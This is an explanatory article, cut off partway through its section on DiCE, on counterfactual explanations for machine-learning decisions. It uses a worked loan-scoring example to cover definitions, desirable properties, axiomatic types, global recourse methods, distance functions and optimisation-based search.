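# Counterfactual explanations for machine learning: types of explainers, the properties they should satisfy, and their criticisms

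## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the facts of a case that would have led to a different decision. For example, a rejected loan applicant might be told, "With an income of 44,000 you would have got the loan." The term comes from philosophy, where a counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened if something had been different. In machine learning, counterfactuals belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to make the outputs of opaque models understandable to people. Researchers have proposed dozens of methods for producing them, mostly for decisions about individuals, such as loans, job applications, bail and medical treatment. Nearly all are post-hoc, meaning they explain an already trained model without changing it, and most are local, meaning they explain one decision at a time.

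### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a model that computes a score from three features of an applicant, with money in thousands:

score = 0.1 · income − 0.2 · debt + 0.3 · years in job

The model approves the loan when the score is at least 3. An applicant earns 30, owes 10 and has held the same job for 2 years. The score is 3.0 − 2.0 + 0.6 = 1.6, so the bank refuses the loan. The applicant is 1.4 points short and could make up the difference in many ways, such as earning 14 more or owing 7 less.

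Comparing the sizes of these changes requires a common scale for money and years. A common choice is to divide each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between people's values for that feature and the feature's median. In the bank's data, this deviation is 10 for income, 4 for debt and 3 for years in the job. Each distance in the last column is the sum of the scaled changes.

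| Altered case (income, debt, years) | Change | Features changed | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44, 10, 2 | income +14 | 1 | 1.40 |
| 30, 10, 6.67 | years +4.67 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 36, 6, 2 | income +6, debt −4 | 2 | 1.60 |
| 30, 3, 2 | debt −7 | 1 | 1.75 |

All four cases score 3, apart from rounding. The income change is the smallest on this scale. On the raw numbers it would be the largest, and staying in the job for another four years and eight months would be the smallest. So which case is "closest" depends on the scale, which someone has to choose before the search starts.

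The applicant could solve a formula this simple on paper, without an explainer. A neural network or a combination of several hundred decision trees is too complex to solve by hand, so a program has to search for the answer.

### The formal definition

Write b for the classifier and x for the factual instance, the case whose decision needs explaining. Each case is a list of features with their values. A counterfactual is another case x′ such that

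b(x′) ≠ b(x), with the difference between x and x′ as small as possible.

The person asking has to name the outcome they want if there are more than two, since a different decision is not necessarily the desired one. The applicant usually sees only a list of the features on which x and x′ differ. In the first row of the table, for example, x′ is a whole hypothetical applicant (44, 10, 2), but the message is only "income 44".

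A counterfactual explainer is a function of the case, the classifier and a set X of known cases:

f(x, b, X) = {x′₁, …, x′ₕ}, with h ≤ k

where k is the number of counterfactuals requested. Most published explainers return one. The reference data X can supply real cases to hand back, or material for building artificial ones. The set can also come back empty, when the explainer finds nothing that changes the decision.

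The phrase "as small as possible" is deliberately open. It can mean changing the fewest features or making the least total change, and these can favor different counterfactuals. In the table, paying off 7 of debt changes only one feature, but the result is further from the original input than combining a raise with a repayment, which changes two.

Definitions also differ on whether x′ must be realistic. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2020) requires counterfactuals to come from a plausible part of the feature space, judged by the training data. Under the looser definition above, an applicant with 60 years in the same job and an income of 30 is still a counterfactual, though a bad one. The looser definition is more useful for comparing explainers, because it lets us measure how often their counterfactuals are implausible.

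### How it differs from other explanations

The best-known alternative is feature importance, which assigns each feature a number for its contribution to the output. For the refused applicant, the simplest such numbers are the terms of the sum: income +3.0, debt −2.0, years in job +0.6. These correctly break down the score, but they don't take the bank's threshold into account. They would be the same if the threshold were 1.5 and the applicant had got the loan, yet a reader could easily conclude from them that debt caused the refusal.

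Martens and Provost make a related complaint about models that classify text in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*. A web page can have thousands of words with non-zero scores. The highest-scoring words have the most influence, but the list does not show which combination of words was enough to put the page in its class. The complaint is weaker for a linear model with three features, where anyone who has the weights and the threshold can work out the counterfactual. Importance scores can also show that debt affects the decision, which the single counterfactual "income 44" does not.

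Contrastive explanations are much closer to counterfactual ones. Karimi and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller's review of social science, which found that people who ask "why P?" usually mean "why P rather than Q?" without stating Q. In *A Survey of Contrastive and Counterfactual Explanation Generation Methods*, Stepin, Alonso and colleagues (2021) distinguish the two by purpose, saying that a contrastive explanation justifies why the output was not something else, while a counterfactual one shows how it could be changed. In practice, a program produces both by finding an x′ and comparing it with x, and many authors use the terms interchangeably.

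Karimi and colleagues make a distinction that matters more to the applicant, between asking what profile would have got the loan and asking what the applicant could have done to get that profile. Answering the first question requires only the model, but answering the second also requires knowing how income, debt and employment affect each other in the world.

A prototype is a typical case that received the *same* decision. Another refused customer, with an income of 28, debt of 9 and 3 years in the job, would show the applicant what refusals look like, but not what would have to change for approval. Adversarial examples are found by much the same search as counterfactuals, but they are small alterations designed to fool a model rather than explain its decision.

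### Where the idea came from

The philosopher David Lewis gave the standard account of counterfactual statements in his book *Counterfactuals* (1973). Roughly, "if A had been so, C would have been so" is true when C holds in the possible worlds closest to ours in which A holds. Explainers reverse this by fixing C, such as an approved loan, and searching for the closest world in which it holds. Like Lewis's account, they need a measure of closeness between worlds, and philosophers never agreed on one.

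Computer scientists reached the same problem from a practical direction. Aggarwal, Chen and Han (2010), in *The Inverse Classification Problem*, asked which features a record should have to receive a desired label, so that a user could work out what actions to take. By 2017, researchers on inverse classification were restricting the search to features that can be changed, assigning a cost to changing each one, and capping the total with a budget. They did not call this work explanation, but later work on counterfactuals also used costs and budgets.

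The explanatory use came with text. In a working paper, Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, set out to explain why a model had put a document in a class, and their later journal article gives the exact definition. An explanation is a set E of words from the document such that

1. removing every word in E changes the predicted class, and
2. removing only some of them does not.

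Martens and Provost's main case was advertising, where firms want to keep their ads off objectionable pages. For one page labelled as adult content, the explanation had six words, including "welcome". That word looked like an error until they remembered that adult sites often open by welcoming visitors and asking them to confirm their age. Explanations typically had about a dozen words, from vocabularies of tens of thousands or more. Because this kind of counterfactual can only delete words present in the document, it can explain why a page was flagged but not why another page wasn't. A page that was not flagged usually lacks countless possible combinations of words, and Martens and Provost treat explaining it as a separate problem.

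Most later work starts from the definition in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). The paper discusses European data protection law and how to explain a decision usefully without exposing millions of parameters or a firm's trade secrets. In its example, an applicant who was refused a loan on an income of £30,000 a year would have been offered one on £45,000. Such a statement can help someone understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. The paper defines a counterfactual as changing some variables while holding all the others constant, and the ideal one changes the values as little as possible. It also provides a loss function for computing counterfactuals.

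Martens and Provost had already published explanations based on deleting words. Wachter and colleagues extended the idea to changing any feature and tied it to the person affected by the decision. They called this a novel type of explanation, which slightly overstates how new it was.

They borrow the form "if q were false, S would not believe p" from the theory of knowledge, and they observe that such a statement describes S's beliefs, which may be wrong. If a man trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn, then "If she weren't a Capricorn, he wouldn't trust her" explains his trust, but it is no evidence about whether Capricorns are trustworthy. Similarly, "With an income of 44 the model would have approved you" describes how the bank's model behaves, but it doesn't show whether people who earn 44 are more likely to repay.

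They also doubted that an explanation should always give the single closest counterfactual. Several different ones may be more useful, depending on what the person can change.

### The properties people ask for

A valid counterfactual can still be useless, so researchers have proposed further properties it should satisfy. They use the names of these properties inconsistently. "Feasibility" can mean plausibility or actionability, and "robustness" often means what the table below calls stability.

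| Property | Meaning | In the loan example | Other names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | The model really gives x′ the desired decision | Income 44 scores 3.0 and passes; 43 scores 2.9 and fails | |
| Proximity | The total change is small | 44 is better than 60 | Similarity |
| Sparsity | Few features change | Income alone, instead of income and debt | Minimality |
| Plausibility | x′ resembles cases in real data | Nobody has 60 years in one job | Feasibility, reliability |
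| Actionability | Only features the person can change do change, in possible directions and ranges | Years in a job cannot be bought | Feasibility, recourse |
| Causal consistency | Features that depend on a changed feature change too | A better-paid job elsewhere resets the years to 0, and the income needed rises to 50 | Causality |
| Diversity | The counterfactuals offered for one case differ from each other | Income 44 or debt 3, instead of incomes of 44, 45 and 46 | |
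| Stability | Similar cases, or repeated runs, get similar explanations | An applicant earning 31 also hears "44" | Robustness |
| Robustness | x′ stays valid after small changes to the model, the input or the way the person carries out the advice | If the bank raises its threshold to 3.2, income 44 no longer passes | |

Some authors also want discriminative power, meaning that a person comparing x and x′ should be able to see why the decisions differ. This is hard to quantify without asking people. Others want the explainer to be fast, or fair in the sense that its advice would still work for an otherwise identical applicant from another ethnic group.

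Researchers interpret even the agreed property names differently. Stepin, in a doctoral thesis on explanations for rule-based models, treats a range such as "income between 5,500 and 6,000" as a kind of diversity, because the person can choose a value within it. Karimi and colleagues split plausibility into three parts: whether the values are possible, whether x′ lies where data are dense, and whether it resembles a typical case.

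### How explainers search

The crudest explainer tries everything. With three features and 20 candidate values for each, that means 8,000 combinations, which is nothing for a computer. With 20 features, changing just three at a time already gives about nine million, each needing a call to the model. Practical explainers use one of four strategies instead:

- **Optimisation.** The designer writes the wanted properties into a loss function, a number that falls as the candidate improves, and runs a standard algorithm to minimise it.
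- **Heuristic search.** The explainer alters the case step by step, taking whichever change looks best at the moment.
- **Instance-based search.** The explainer looks through a dataset for the most similar cases that received the other decision.
- **Decision trees.** The explainer trains a small tree to imitate the model, then reads off which branches lead to the other decision.

The last two could pass as special kinds of heuristic search, but they behave differently enough to deserve their own names.

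Explainers of all four types can also be classified in two other ways. A model-agnostic explainer needs only the model's outputs, while a model-specific one needs more, such as gradients or the structure of a tree. An endogenous explainer reuses real cases, or at least real feature values, while an exogenous one generates new ones. Endogenous explainers have an advantage in plausibility because every value they return comes from real data.

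### The surveys

Surveys of this literature differ in focus. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (Verma, Boonsanong and colleagues, 2024) assesses algorithms against a rubric of desirable properties. Three authors released the first version in 2020. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey of surveys, counts 39 methods in that version, and others have repeated the number. *ACM Computing Surveys* published the revised version, with six authors and a new title, in December 2024, so the earlier count can't be assumed to hold for it.

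Karimi and colleagues focus on algorithmic recourse, the actions by which a person can reverse an unfavourable decision. They classify more than 50 technical papers in a table by the models each algorithm handles, the constraints it supports and the access it needs. They found that the vast majority produce explanations but do not recommend actions. They warn against reading the table as a ranking, because the papers tested their algorithms in different settings.

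Stepin and colleagues' survey goes back the furthest, covering 113 studies from as early as the 1970s. They review theories of explanation from several disciplines as well as the algorithms, and check how much the algorithms draw on those theories. Their survey is the best one for definitions, but Karimi and colleagues' is better for choosing a recourse method.

Newer surveys tend to cover one part of the field. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (Jiang, Leofante and colleagues) covers only robustness. *A Survey on Graph Counterfactual Explanations* (Prado-Romero, Prenkaj and colleagues, 2024) covers only models that work on graphs, such as molecules, and still discusses fourteen methods and nineteen metrics.

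## Choosing between explanations of one decision, a group and a whole class

The explanation "income 44" guarantees a loan only to an applicant who owes 10 and has held a job for 2 years. Another applicant with an income of 44 and the same 2 years in a job, but a debt of 20, scores only 1.0, and the bank refuses that loan too. A loan officer who read the explanation as a rule about incomes would be wrong about the second applicant. A designer therefore has to decide whom the explanation should cover and how strong its guarantee should be before picking a search method.

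Most work on counterfactuals skipped this choice. *Ranking counterfactual explanations* (2025) noted that researchers had written axioms (formally stated requirements) for explanations of why a model made a decision, but not for counterfactual explanations. Amgoud and Cooper proposed nine in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026). They took three from *Axiomatic Foundations of Explainability* (Amgoud and Ben-Naim, 2022) and worked out which axioms an explainer can satisfy together.

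### Nine axioms and five types

Their example is a classifier that decides where to take a friend, given the temperature and the friend's favourite activity. It has only nine possible cases:

| | Climbing | Reading | Skiing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hot** | beach (x1) | beach (x6) | beach (x7) |
| **Mild** | mountain (x2) | cinema (x8) | cinema (x9) |
| **Freezing** | cinema (x5) | cinema (x3) | mountain (x4) |

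An explanation in this framework is a set of feature values, such as {hot} or {mild, reading}, that serves as either a necessary or a sufficient reason. A necessary reason lists values the case already has, without which the decision would have been different. A sufficient reason, such as "income 44", lists values that would change the decision if they were present.

The axioms also refer to core values. A value is core to a class if every case in that class has it. Hot is core to the beach class, while the mountain and cinema classes have no core values.

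| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Success | Every case gets at least one explanation |
| Non-Triviality | No explanation is empty |
| Equivalence | Cases with the same decision get the same explanations |
| Feasibility | The explanation contains only values the case already has |
| Coreness | The explanation contains only core values of the case's class |
| Sceptical Validity | Replacing all the values in the explanation, and no others, changes the decision whatever the new values are |
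| Novelty | The explanation contains only values the case lacks |
| Strong Validity | Every possible case with these values gets a different decision from the one being explained |
| Weak Validity | Putting these values into the case changes its decision |

"Feasibility" here means neither plausibility nor actionability.

No explainer satisfies all nine axioms. Amgoud and Cooper prove that five combinations of axioms each match one of five types of explanation. An explainer satisfies a combination if and only if every explanation it returns is of the matching type. The last two columns give the explanations for x1, a hot day with a climber, and x3, a freezing day with a reader.

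| Type | Axioms | x1 (beach) | x3 (cinema) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Coreness, Non-Triviality | hot | none |
| Local necessary reason | Feasibility, Sceptical Validity | hot; hot + climbing | none |
| Global sufficient reason | Strong Validity | mild; freezing; 6 full cases | hot; 5 full cases |
| Sceptical sufficient reason (local) | Novelty, Strong Validity | mild; freezing; 4 full cases | hot; 3 full cases |
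| Credulous sufficient reason (local) | Novelty, Weak Validity | mild; freezing; 4 full cases | hot; skiing; 3 full cases |

The "full cases" are complete combinations that lead to a different decision, such as mild + reading for x1. They are correct but add little to the shorter explanations.

Hot is a necessary reason for x1 because all the beach decisions are in the hot row. If the day were mild or freezing instead, the friend would go somewhere else. This holds for the whole class, so hot is a global reason as well as a local one.

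By contrast, x3 has no part whose replacement always changes the decision, although some changes to x3 do alter it. The reader still goes to the cinema if the freezing day turns mild, or if the reader takes up climbing instead. Changing both values can also leave the decision unchanged, because a skier on a mild day goes to the cinema too.

A credulous reason has to lead to a different decision in the case at hand, while a sceptical one has to do so in every case that contains it. Putting skiing into x3 gives a freezing day with a skier, and the decision becomes the mountain. This only works because the day is freezing, so skiing is a credulous reason but not a sceptical one. Hot is a sceptical reason for x3, since no hot day leads to the cinema.

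### Why an explainer cannot have everything

Amgoud and Cooper list seven sets of axioms that no explainer can satisfy together. The holiday table proves that Success, Feasibility and Sceptical Validity are one such set. Success requires an explanation for every case, including x3. Feasibility limits the candidates for x3 to freezing, reading, both or neither. The previous section's argument about x3 rules out the first three, and an empty explanation fails because replacing nothing leaves the decision unchanged.

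The same table shows that Success, Non-Triviality, Equivalence and Feasibility cannot all hold together. Cases x2 (mild, climbing) and x4 (freezing, skiing) both lead to the mountain, so Equivalence requires them to have the same explanations. Feasibility then allows those explanations to contain only values that both cases have, and they share none. This problem arises whenever a whole class is explained by features its members already have and two of those members have no values in common.

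Success, Novelty and Strong Validity also conflict. Suppose a bank lends only to people who have both a job and a guarantor, and it refuses an applicant who has a job but no guarantor. "Get a guarantor" fails Strong Validity because the bank refuses unemployed people with guarantors. "Have a job and a guarantor" guarantees approval but fails Novelty because it repeats something the applicant already has. Advice that mentions only the changes therefore depends on facts it leaves out, in this case that the applicant keeps the job.

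Amgoud and Cooper also prove that their list is complete. Apart from these seven conflicts and a few simple implications between axioms, every combination has some explainer that satisfies it.

An explainer that satisfies more axioms isn't necessarily better, though. One that never returns anything satisfies eight of the nine, because every axiom except Success only restricts the explanations an explainer does return. Sufficient reasons also satisfy Sceptical Validity trivially. The case doesn't have the values in the explanation, so there is nothing to replace or test.

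### What existing explainers return

According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing explainers return credulous sufficient reasons. These include explainers that minimise the number of changed features and those that minimise a distance, such as the method of Wachter and colleagues. Each looks for one nearby case with a different decision and reports the values that are new in it, which is how Amgoud and Cooper define a credulous reason. The main exceptions are two explainers from the earlier paper with Ben-Naim, which return global necessary reasons. Two other proposals identify values whose replacement could change the decision, but they generally don't specify the new values, which leaves the user with little to act on. Amgoud and Cooper found no earlier work on the other three types.

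Credulous reasons have the advantage that one always exists as long as the model makes more than one decision, though it may require an impossible change, such as a lower age. Amgoud and Cooper nevertheless conclude that necessary reasons, where they exist, suit people better. Necessary reasons are shorter, and "not hot" covers both mild and freezing. Amgoud and Cooper base this conclusion on findings from cognitive science that people like concise explanations, and did not test their five types on anyone.

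Necessary reasons work best for features with few possible values. With yes/no features, there is only one value to switch to, so any change that reverses the decision gives a necessary reason. For numerical features such as income and debt, credulous advice with a specific target is usually the only kind of local explanation available. The refused loan applicant, for example, has no necessary reason. "Your income of 30" doesn't qualify because an income of 31 also leads to a refusal, and the same is true of debt, years in the job and every combination of them.

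### Explaining many decisions at once

In the axiomatic framework, "global" means that a guarantee holds for every possible case. Most methods called global counterfactuals take the people a model has refused and look for a small number of changes that would get most of them approved. They report the percentage of these people for whom the changes would work, rather than guaranteeing a result for every case.

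Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024), in *GLANCE*, judge such a set of actions by three numbers:

- **effectiveness**, the share of refused people for whom at least one action works (other authors call this coverage)
- **average cost**, taking the cheapest action that works for each person, and counting only people for whom one does
- **size**, the number of actions in the set

Advice that works for more people in a group may require more of each person. Consider a bank that approves anyone with an income of at least 40 and a debt of at most 8. Ana earns 34 and owes 6, so she needs 6 more income. Ben earns 50 and owes 12, so he needs to repay 4. If the bank can publish only one piece of advice, "earn 6 more" helps only Ana and "repay 4" helps only Ben, so either has an effectiveness of 50%. "Earn 6 more and repay 4" helps both, but requires each of them to make an unnecessary change.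 Kavouras and colleagues point out that the best action for a group may not be the best for any individual in it, so picking from a list of good local counterfactuals can miss it.

**AReS**, short for Actionable Recourse Summaries, describes groups and their advice in rules. Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*, use two levels. The outer condition names a subgroup, and the inner rule gives a change, for example "among foreign workers: if income is between 30 and 40, raise it to between 40 and 50". AReS builds these as follows:

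1. It sorts numerical features into bins and finds combinations of values that are common in the data, appearing in at least 1% of cases in the published experiments.
2. It assembles the combinations into candidate rules.
3. It selects a set of rules by a weighted score, which rises with the number of people covered and falls with the number of failed recommendations, the difficulty of the features involved and the size of the changes.

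Limits on size keep the result readable. In the experiments, the limits were 20 rules, 10 subgroups and 7 conditions per rule. An auditor can also choose which features define the subgroups, such as race or sex.

The difficulty of changing each feature has to come from somewhere, and Rawal and Lakkaraju suggest asking experts to compare features in pairs. If βᵢ is the difficulty of feature i, the probability that an expert rates i as harder to change than j is

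pᵢⱼ = e^βᵢ / (e^βᵢ + e^βⱼ)

so the difficulties can be estimated from the experts' answers. This is a sensible idea, but the experiments used randomly generated comparisons, so they don't show that real experts would produce useful costs. The bins are another weak point. With too few of them the advice becomes unrealistic, and with too many the search takes too long, as *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports.

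**GLOBE-CE** fixes the direction of the change and lets its size vary. Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni (2023), in *GLOBE-CE*, write the counterfactual as

x′ = x + kδ

where δ is the same for the whole group and k is different for each person. In their experiments, the program samples many random directions of equal cost, keeps the one that gets the most people approved, and then finds the smallest k that works for each person. It can add further directions to reach people the first one misses.

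In the bank model from the previous section, let δ be "income +2, debt −1", which raises the score by 0.4. An applicant who is 0.4 short needs k = 1. The original applicant, 1.4 short, needs k = 3.5, or 7 more income and 3.5 less debt. Someone 2 points short needs k = 5. A single fixed action that worked for all three would require 10 more income and 5 less debt from everyone.

It is less obvious what "three and a half times" a change of job category would mean. Ley and colleagues give each possible category its own slot, with a 1 for the person's current category and a 0 for the rest. They add kδ and take the category with the highest total. If δ is largest for category m, a person in category i moves to m once

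k > 1 / (δₘ − δᵢ)

and otherwise stays put. Everyone who moves therefore ends up in the same category, and raising k simply adds more starting categories to the list. The output becomes a chart of if-then rules. On a dataset of German loan applicants, moving people to one particular account status reversed 81.2% of the refusals. Further rules about telephones and employment brought the total to 93.9%.

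Kavouras and colleagues object that a direction with varying sizes is a collection of separate actions, possibly as many as there are people. Ley and colleagues argue that a range of sizes is easy to read, unlike a range of directions. Both are right, but for different readers. An auditor can compare the distribution of the size k for men and women, but a bank that wants to print three recommendations in a leaflet needs actual amounts.

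**GLANCE** is designed for the leaflet. Its main version, C-GLANCE, first divides the refused people into many small clusters of similar cases. It then uses an ordinary local explainer to generate several different actions for the average member of each cluster. Next, it repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until the requested number remains. The distance between two clusters is the distance between their average members plus the distance between their average actions. For each final cluster, C-GLANCE picks the action that works for the most members.

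This differs from ordinary clustering because it uses the distance between actions. Two people with little in common may need the same change, such as less debt, while two similar people may need different changes if they are on either side of a bend in the model's decision boundary.

Each person can take the easiest action that works for them from C-GLANCE's final list, whichever cluster it came from. The other version, T-GLANCE, splits people with a decision tree, using features the user selects, and assigns one action to each branch. This suits a policy such as helping applicants under 25 to take one action and older applicants to take another.

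**T-CREx** (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2024, *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse*) also uses trees, but returns ranges instead of fixed changes. Each rule is a region of cases, such as "debt below 8 and income above 40". A rule is valid if it contains a minimum share of realistic cases and the model gives the desired decision to, say, 90% of them. This is close to a global sufficient reason, except that the guarantee covers most realistic cases in the region instead of every possible case.

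To find the rules, T-CREx trains a tree to imitate the model and keeps the largest regions that are valid. It then finds the best rule for each case. Extending the edges of all the regions divides the space of cases into a grid, and everyone in the same cell has to change the same features to satisfy a given rule. T-CREx chooses the rule that requires the fewest changes and settles ties by choosing the one that contains more realistic cases, so a single rule is best throughout each cell. A second tree merges neighbouring cells with the same best rule into "metarules", which state who should use that rule. T-CREx can then explain an individual decision by looking up the metarule that applies to it.

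In a census dataset where the model predicts high or low income, Bewley and colleagues consider an unmarried 45-year-old without a degree who works 35 hours a week. The rule is to be married and have at least a bachelor's degree, *while keeping* age between 40 and 51 and hours at 40 or below. At 55, the same person would need to be married, have the degree and work at least 41 hours a week. The "while keeping" part gives the facts on which the advice depends, which "get a guarantor" left out.

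### When a developer or auditor needs more than local explanations

Global methods are most clearly useful before a model is deployed. Rawal and Lakkaraju argue that local counterfactuals help people once a model has refused them, but don't help anyone decide whether the model is fit to use. A developer could generate a local counterfactual for every refusal in the test data, but would have thousands to read.

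A simple way to explain decisions about a group is to average the explanations of individual decisions. Rawal and Lakkaraju tested this with a model that required people of one race to change twice as many features as others. They showed 21 participants either AReS rules or averaged local explanations. Of those shown AReS rules, 90% noticed the bias and 70% described it correctly, while two of the ten shown averages noticed it and none could describe it. But the model was itself a two-level set of rules, the same form as AReS's output, which gave AReS a considerable advantage. In follow-up tests with 36 more people, AReS still did much better on a neural network, where 88.9% noticed the bias, against 44.4% with averages. On a logistic regression model, equal numbers noticed it, though AReS users described it correctly more often.

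Readable rules can also mislead. In a study by Ley and colleagues, a model's requirements were stricter for women than for men on paper. But most of the women it rejected already met the stricter condition and lacked only health insurance, while most of the rejected men needed two changes, so getting approved was harder for men on average. Seven of the eight participants who saw AReS rules reported a bias, but none described it correctly. Seven of the eight who saw GLOBE-CE's output did, because it included how many people each rule applied to. Eight people per group is very few, but whatever the exact numbers, an auditor can't compare the burden on two groups without knowing how many people each rule applies to.

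The search for explanations can also create or hide a bias. Suppose men and women both need an income increase of 5, but the program happens to find a change of 5 for men and 8 for women. The model then looks unfair because the search was poor. Low coverage has a similar effect, because an explanation that works only for the people closest to approval makes the changes a group needs look small. In *CEL*, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) found that AReS changed the decision for only 17% of cases in a census dataset. Auditors should therefore check coverage before they compare the changes each group needs. Rawal and Lakkaraju recommend running AReS several times with different settings and treating any bias it finds as a reason to investigate, not as proof.

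A local explanation is usually better for the person who was refused. Ana has no reason to repay 4 just because Ben needs to. Global methods can also return changes nobody can make. T-CREx cannot exclude them, and in a diabetes dataset its rule for several patients amounted to being younger. That is useless as medical advice, but a developer would want to know that a change in age alone could change the model's diagnosis.

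## Finding a close counterfactual by optimisation and heuristic search

To find a nearby case that the model would have approved, a program needs a distance function and a search method. Wachter and colleagues found that the result depended heavily on the distance function and little on the optimiser. This is because a good search returns whichever approved case the distance function ranks as closest.

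### Choosing a distance

| Distance | Formula | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted L1 | Σ \|xⱼ − x′ⱼ\| / MADⱼ | Larger changes to few features |
| L2 (Euclidean) | √Σ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)², usually after scaling | Small changes to many features |
| Gower | average of \|xⱼ − x′ⱼ\| / rangeⱼ for numbers, and of 0 (same) or 1 (different) for categories | Like L1, but also handles categories |
| L0 | number of features where xⱼ ≠ x′ⱼ | Few changes of any size |

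MAD is the median absolute deviation, as in the loan example. The refused applicant needs 1.4 more points. Improving a feature by one MAD adds 1.0 points for income, 0.8 for debt and 0.9 for years in the job.

Weighted L1 adds up the scaled changes, so the smallest total comes from changing only the feature that adds the most points per scaled unit. Here that means income +14, for a total of 1.4. L2 squares the changes before adding them, so one large change counts for more than several small ones. With the same scaling, minimising L2 changes all three features, giving income +5.7, debt −1.8 and years +1.5. On the raw numbers, the result would be income +1, debt −2 and years +3, because another year in the job would count the same as another thousand in income.

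Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race. They looked for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With unscaled L2, one student's grade average had to rise from 2.7 to 8.4, because grade averages vary much less than exam scores, so even a large change for a grade average added little to the distance. With L2 scaled by the standard deviation, the grade average rose only to 2.9, and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.1. With weighted L1, the grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose to 34.9.

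Outliers affect the MAD less than the standard deviation, and they affect Gower's ranges most of all. If a single customer earning a million makes the range of incomes ten times wider, every change in income adds only a tenth as much to the distance. The MAD can be 0, though, as it is for debt if more than half of the customers have none, and the formula then divides by zero. *DECE* (Cheng, Ming and Qu, 2020), a visual tool for exploring counterfactuals, avoids this by dividing by (1 + MAD) times the range.

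The number of changed features is not enough on its own, since income +14 and income +1,000 both count as one change. Designers therefore combine it with another distance. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, define the cost as

L2 distance + γ · (number of changed features)

For the loan applicant, the optimal counterfactual changes all three features when γ is below about 0.15, income and years when γ is between 0.15 and 0.36, and only income when γ is above 0.36.

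### Wachter's loss, and why it stops short

Wachter and colleagues search for the x′ that minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where f is the model's output, y′ is the output the person wants and d is the distance. The first term penalises missing the target, and λ sets how much that matters compared with staying close. Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce a loss. Here the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the input, so the same optimisers work. The procedure is:

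1. Start from a random x′ with a small λ.
2. Minimise the loss.
3. If f(x′) is still too far from y′, raise λ and minimise again.
4. Repeat from other random starting points and keep the best result.

For the loan, let f be the score and y′ the threshold of 3. Weighted L1 changes only income, so let u be the income change divided by its MAD of 10. The score is then 1.6 + u, and the loss is

λ(1.4 − u)² + u

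Setting its derivative to zero gives 1.4 − u = 1/(2λ), so the counterfactual falls short of the threshold by 1/(2λ) points at any finite λ.

| λ | Income change | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | none | 1.6 |
| 1 | +9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | +13.5 | 2.95 |
| 100 | +13.95 | 2.995 |

The squared penalty causes the shortfall. Close to the threshold, a little more income adds as much distance as before but removes almost no penalty. Without a tolerance, the loop would therefore never stop. With a tolerance of 0.05, it would stop at λ = 10 and return an income of 43.5, at which the bank would refuse the applicant again. In a diabetes example, Wachter and colleagues asked what would give three women a risk score of 0.5. All three counterfactuals scored 0.51, which would be too high for a woman who wanted to get below 0.5.

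One remedy is to aim past the threshold. With a target of 3.1 and λ = 10, the search ends at an income of 44.5 and a score of 3.05. Another is to replace the squared penalty with an unsquared one, λ · max(0, 3 − f(x′)), which does not penalise scores above 3. Any λ above 1 then leads to an income of exactly 44. DECE uses a loss of this kind, but it also rounds features such as the number of pregnancies to realistic values. Rounding can push a case back across the boundary, so DECE has a further step to repair the rounded cases. With any loss, the program should run the final, rounded case through the model before showing it to anyone.

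Categorical features cause a different problem, because the optimiser treats every feature as a continuous number. The law school data coded white as 0 and black as 1, and some of the first counterfactuals had a race of 0.3 or −0.4. Limiting the values to between 0 and 1 would still allow 0.3. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search once with race fixed at 0 and once with it fixed at 1, and kept the closer counterfactual.

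The counterfactuals for the two black students in their example then changed race to white, which is evidence that the model used race. The counterfactuals for the white students didn't change race, but Wachter and colleagues point out that this doesn't show race was irrelevant to those predictions. The number of runs their fix requires also grows quickly, reaching 1,024 with ten yes/no features.

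### Adding more terms

Wachter's loss covers only validity and proximity. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, show how later methods extended it:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′) + g(x′ − x) + l(x′; X), with x′ in A

A is the set of cases the person is allowed to reach, which excludes cases that change features such as country of birth. The term g penalises the number of changed features, or uses the L1 norm to encourage fewer changes. The term l penalises cases that are unlike the training data X, for example by their distance from the nearest real case.

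DECE enforces A during the search by setting the gradient of each fixed feature to zero, so the optimiser never moves it, and by pulling the other features back into their permitted ranges at regular intervals. To limit the number of changes, DECE runs the search twice, and the second run can move only the features that changed the most in the first.

Every extra term needs a weight, and the terms can conflict. Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2023), in a paper on the R software package *counterfactuals*, note that sparsity and proximity tend to go together, because a case with few changes is usually close to the original. Proximity conflicts with validity, because a case close to the original tends to get a similar prediction.

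### DiCE: several counterfactuals at once

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, which searches for k counterfactuals c₁, …, cₖ together. It minimises

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term is for validity, the second for proximity and the third for diversity.

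DiCE encourages validity through yloss, which is max(0, 1 − logit) when the person wants the positive outcome. The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The penalty disappears once the logit reaches 1, a probability of about 73%, which leaves a margin above the usual threshold of 50%. If DiCE instead penalised the distance between the predicted probability and 1, it would keep changing the case long after the model had approved it.

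**Diversity.** K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, with entries

Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

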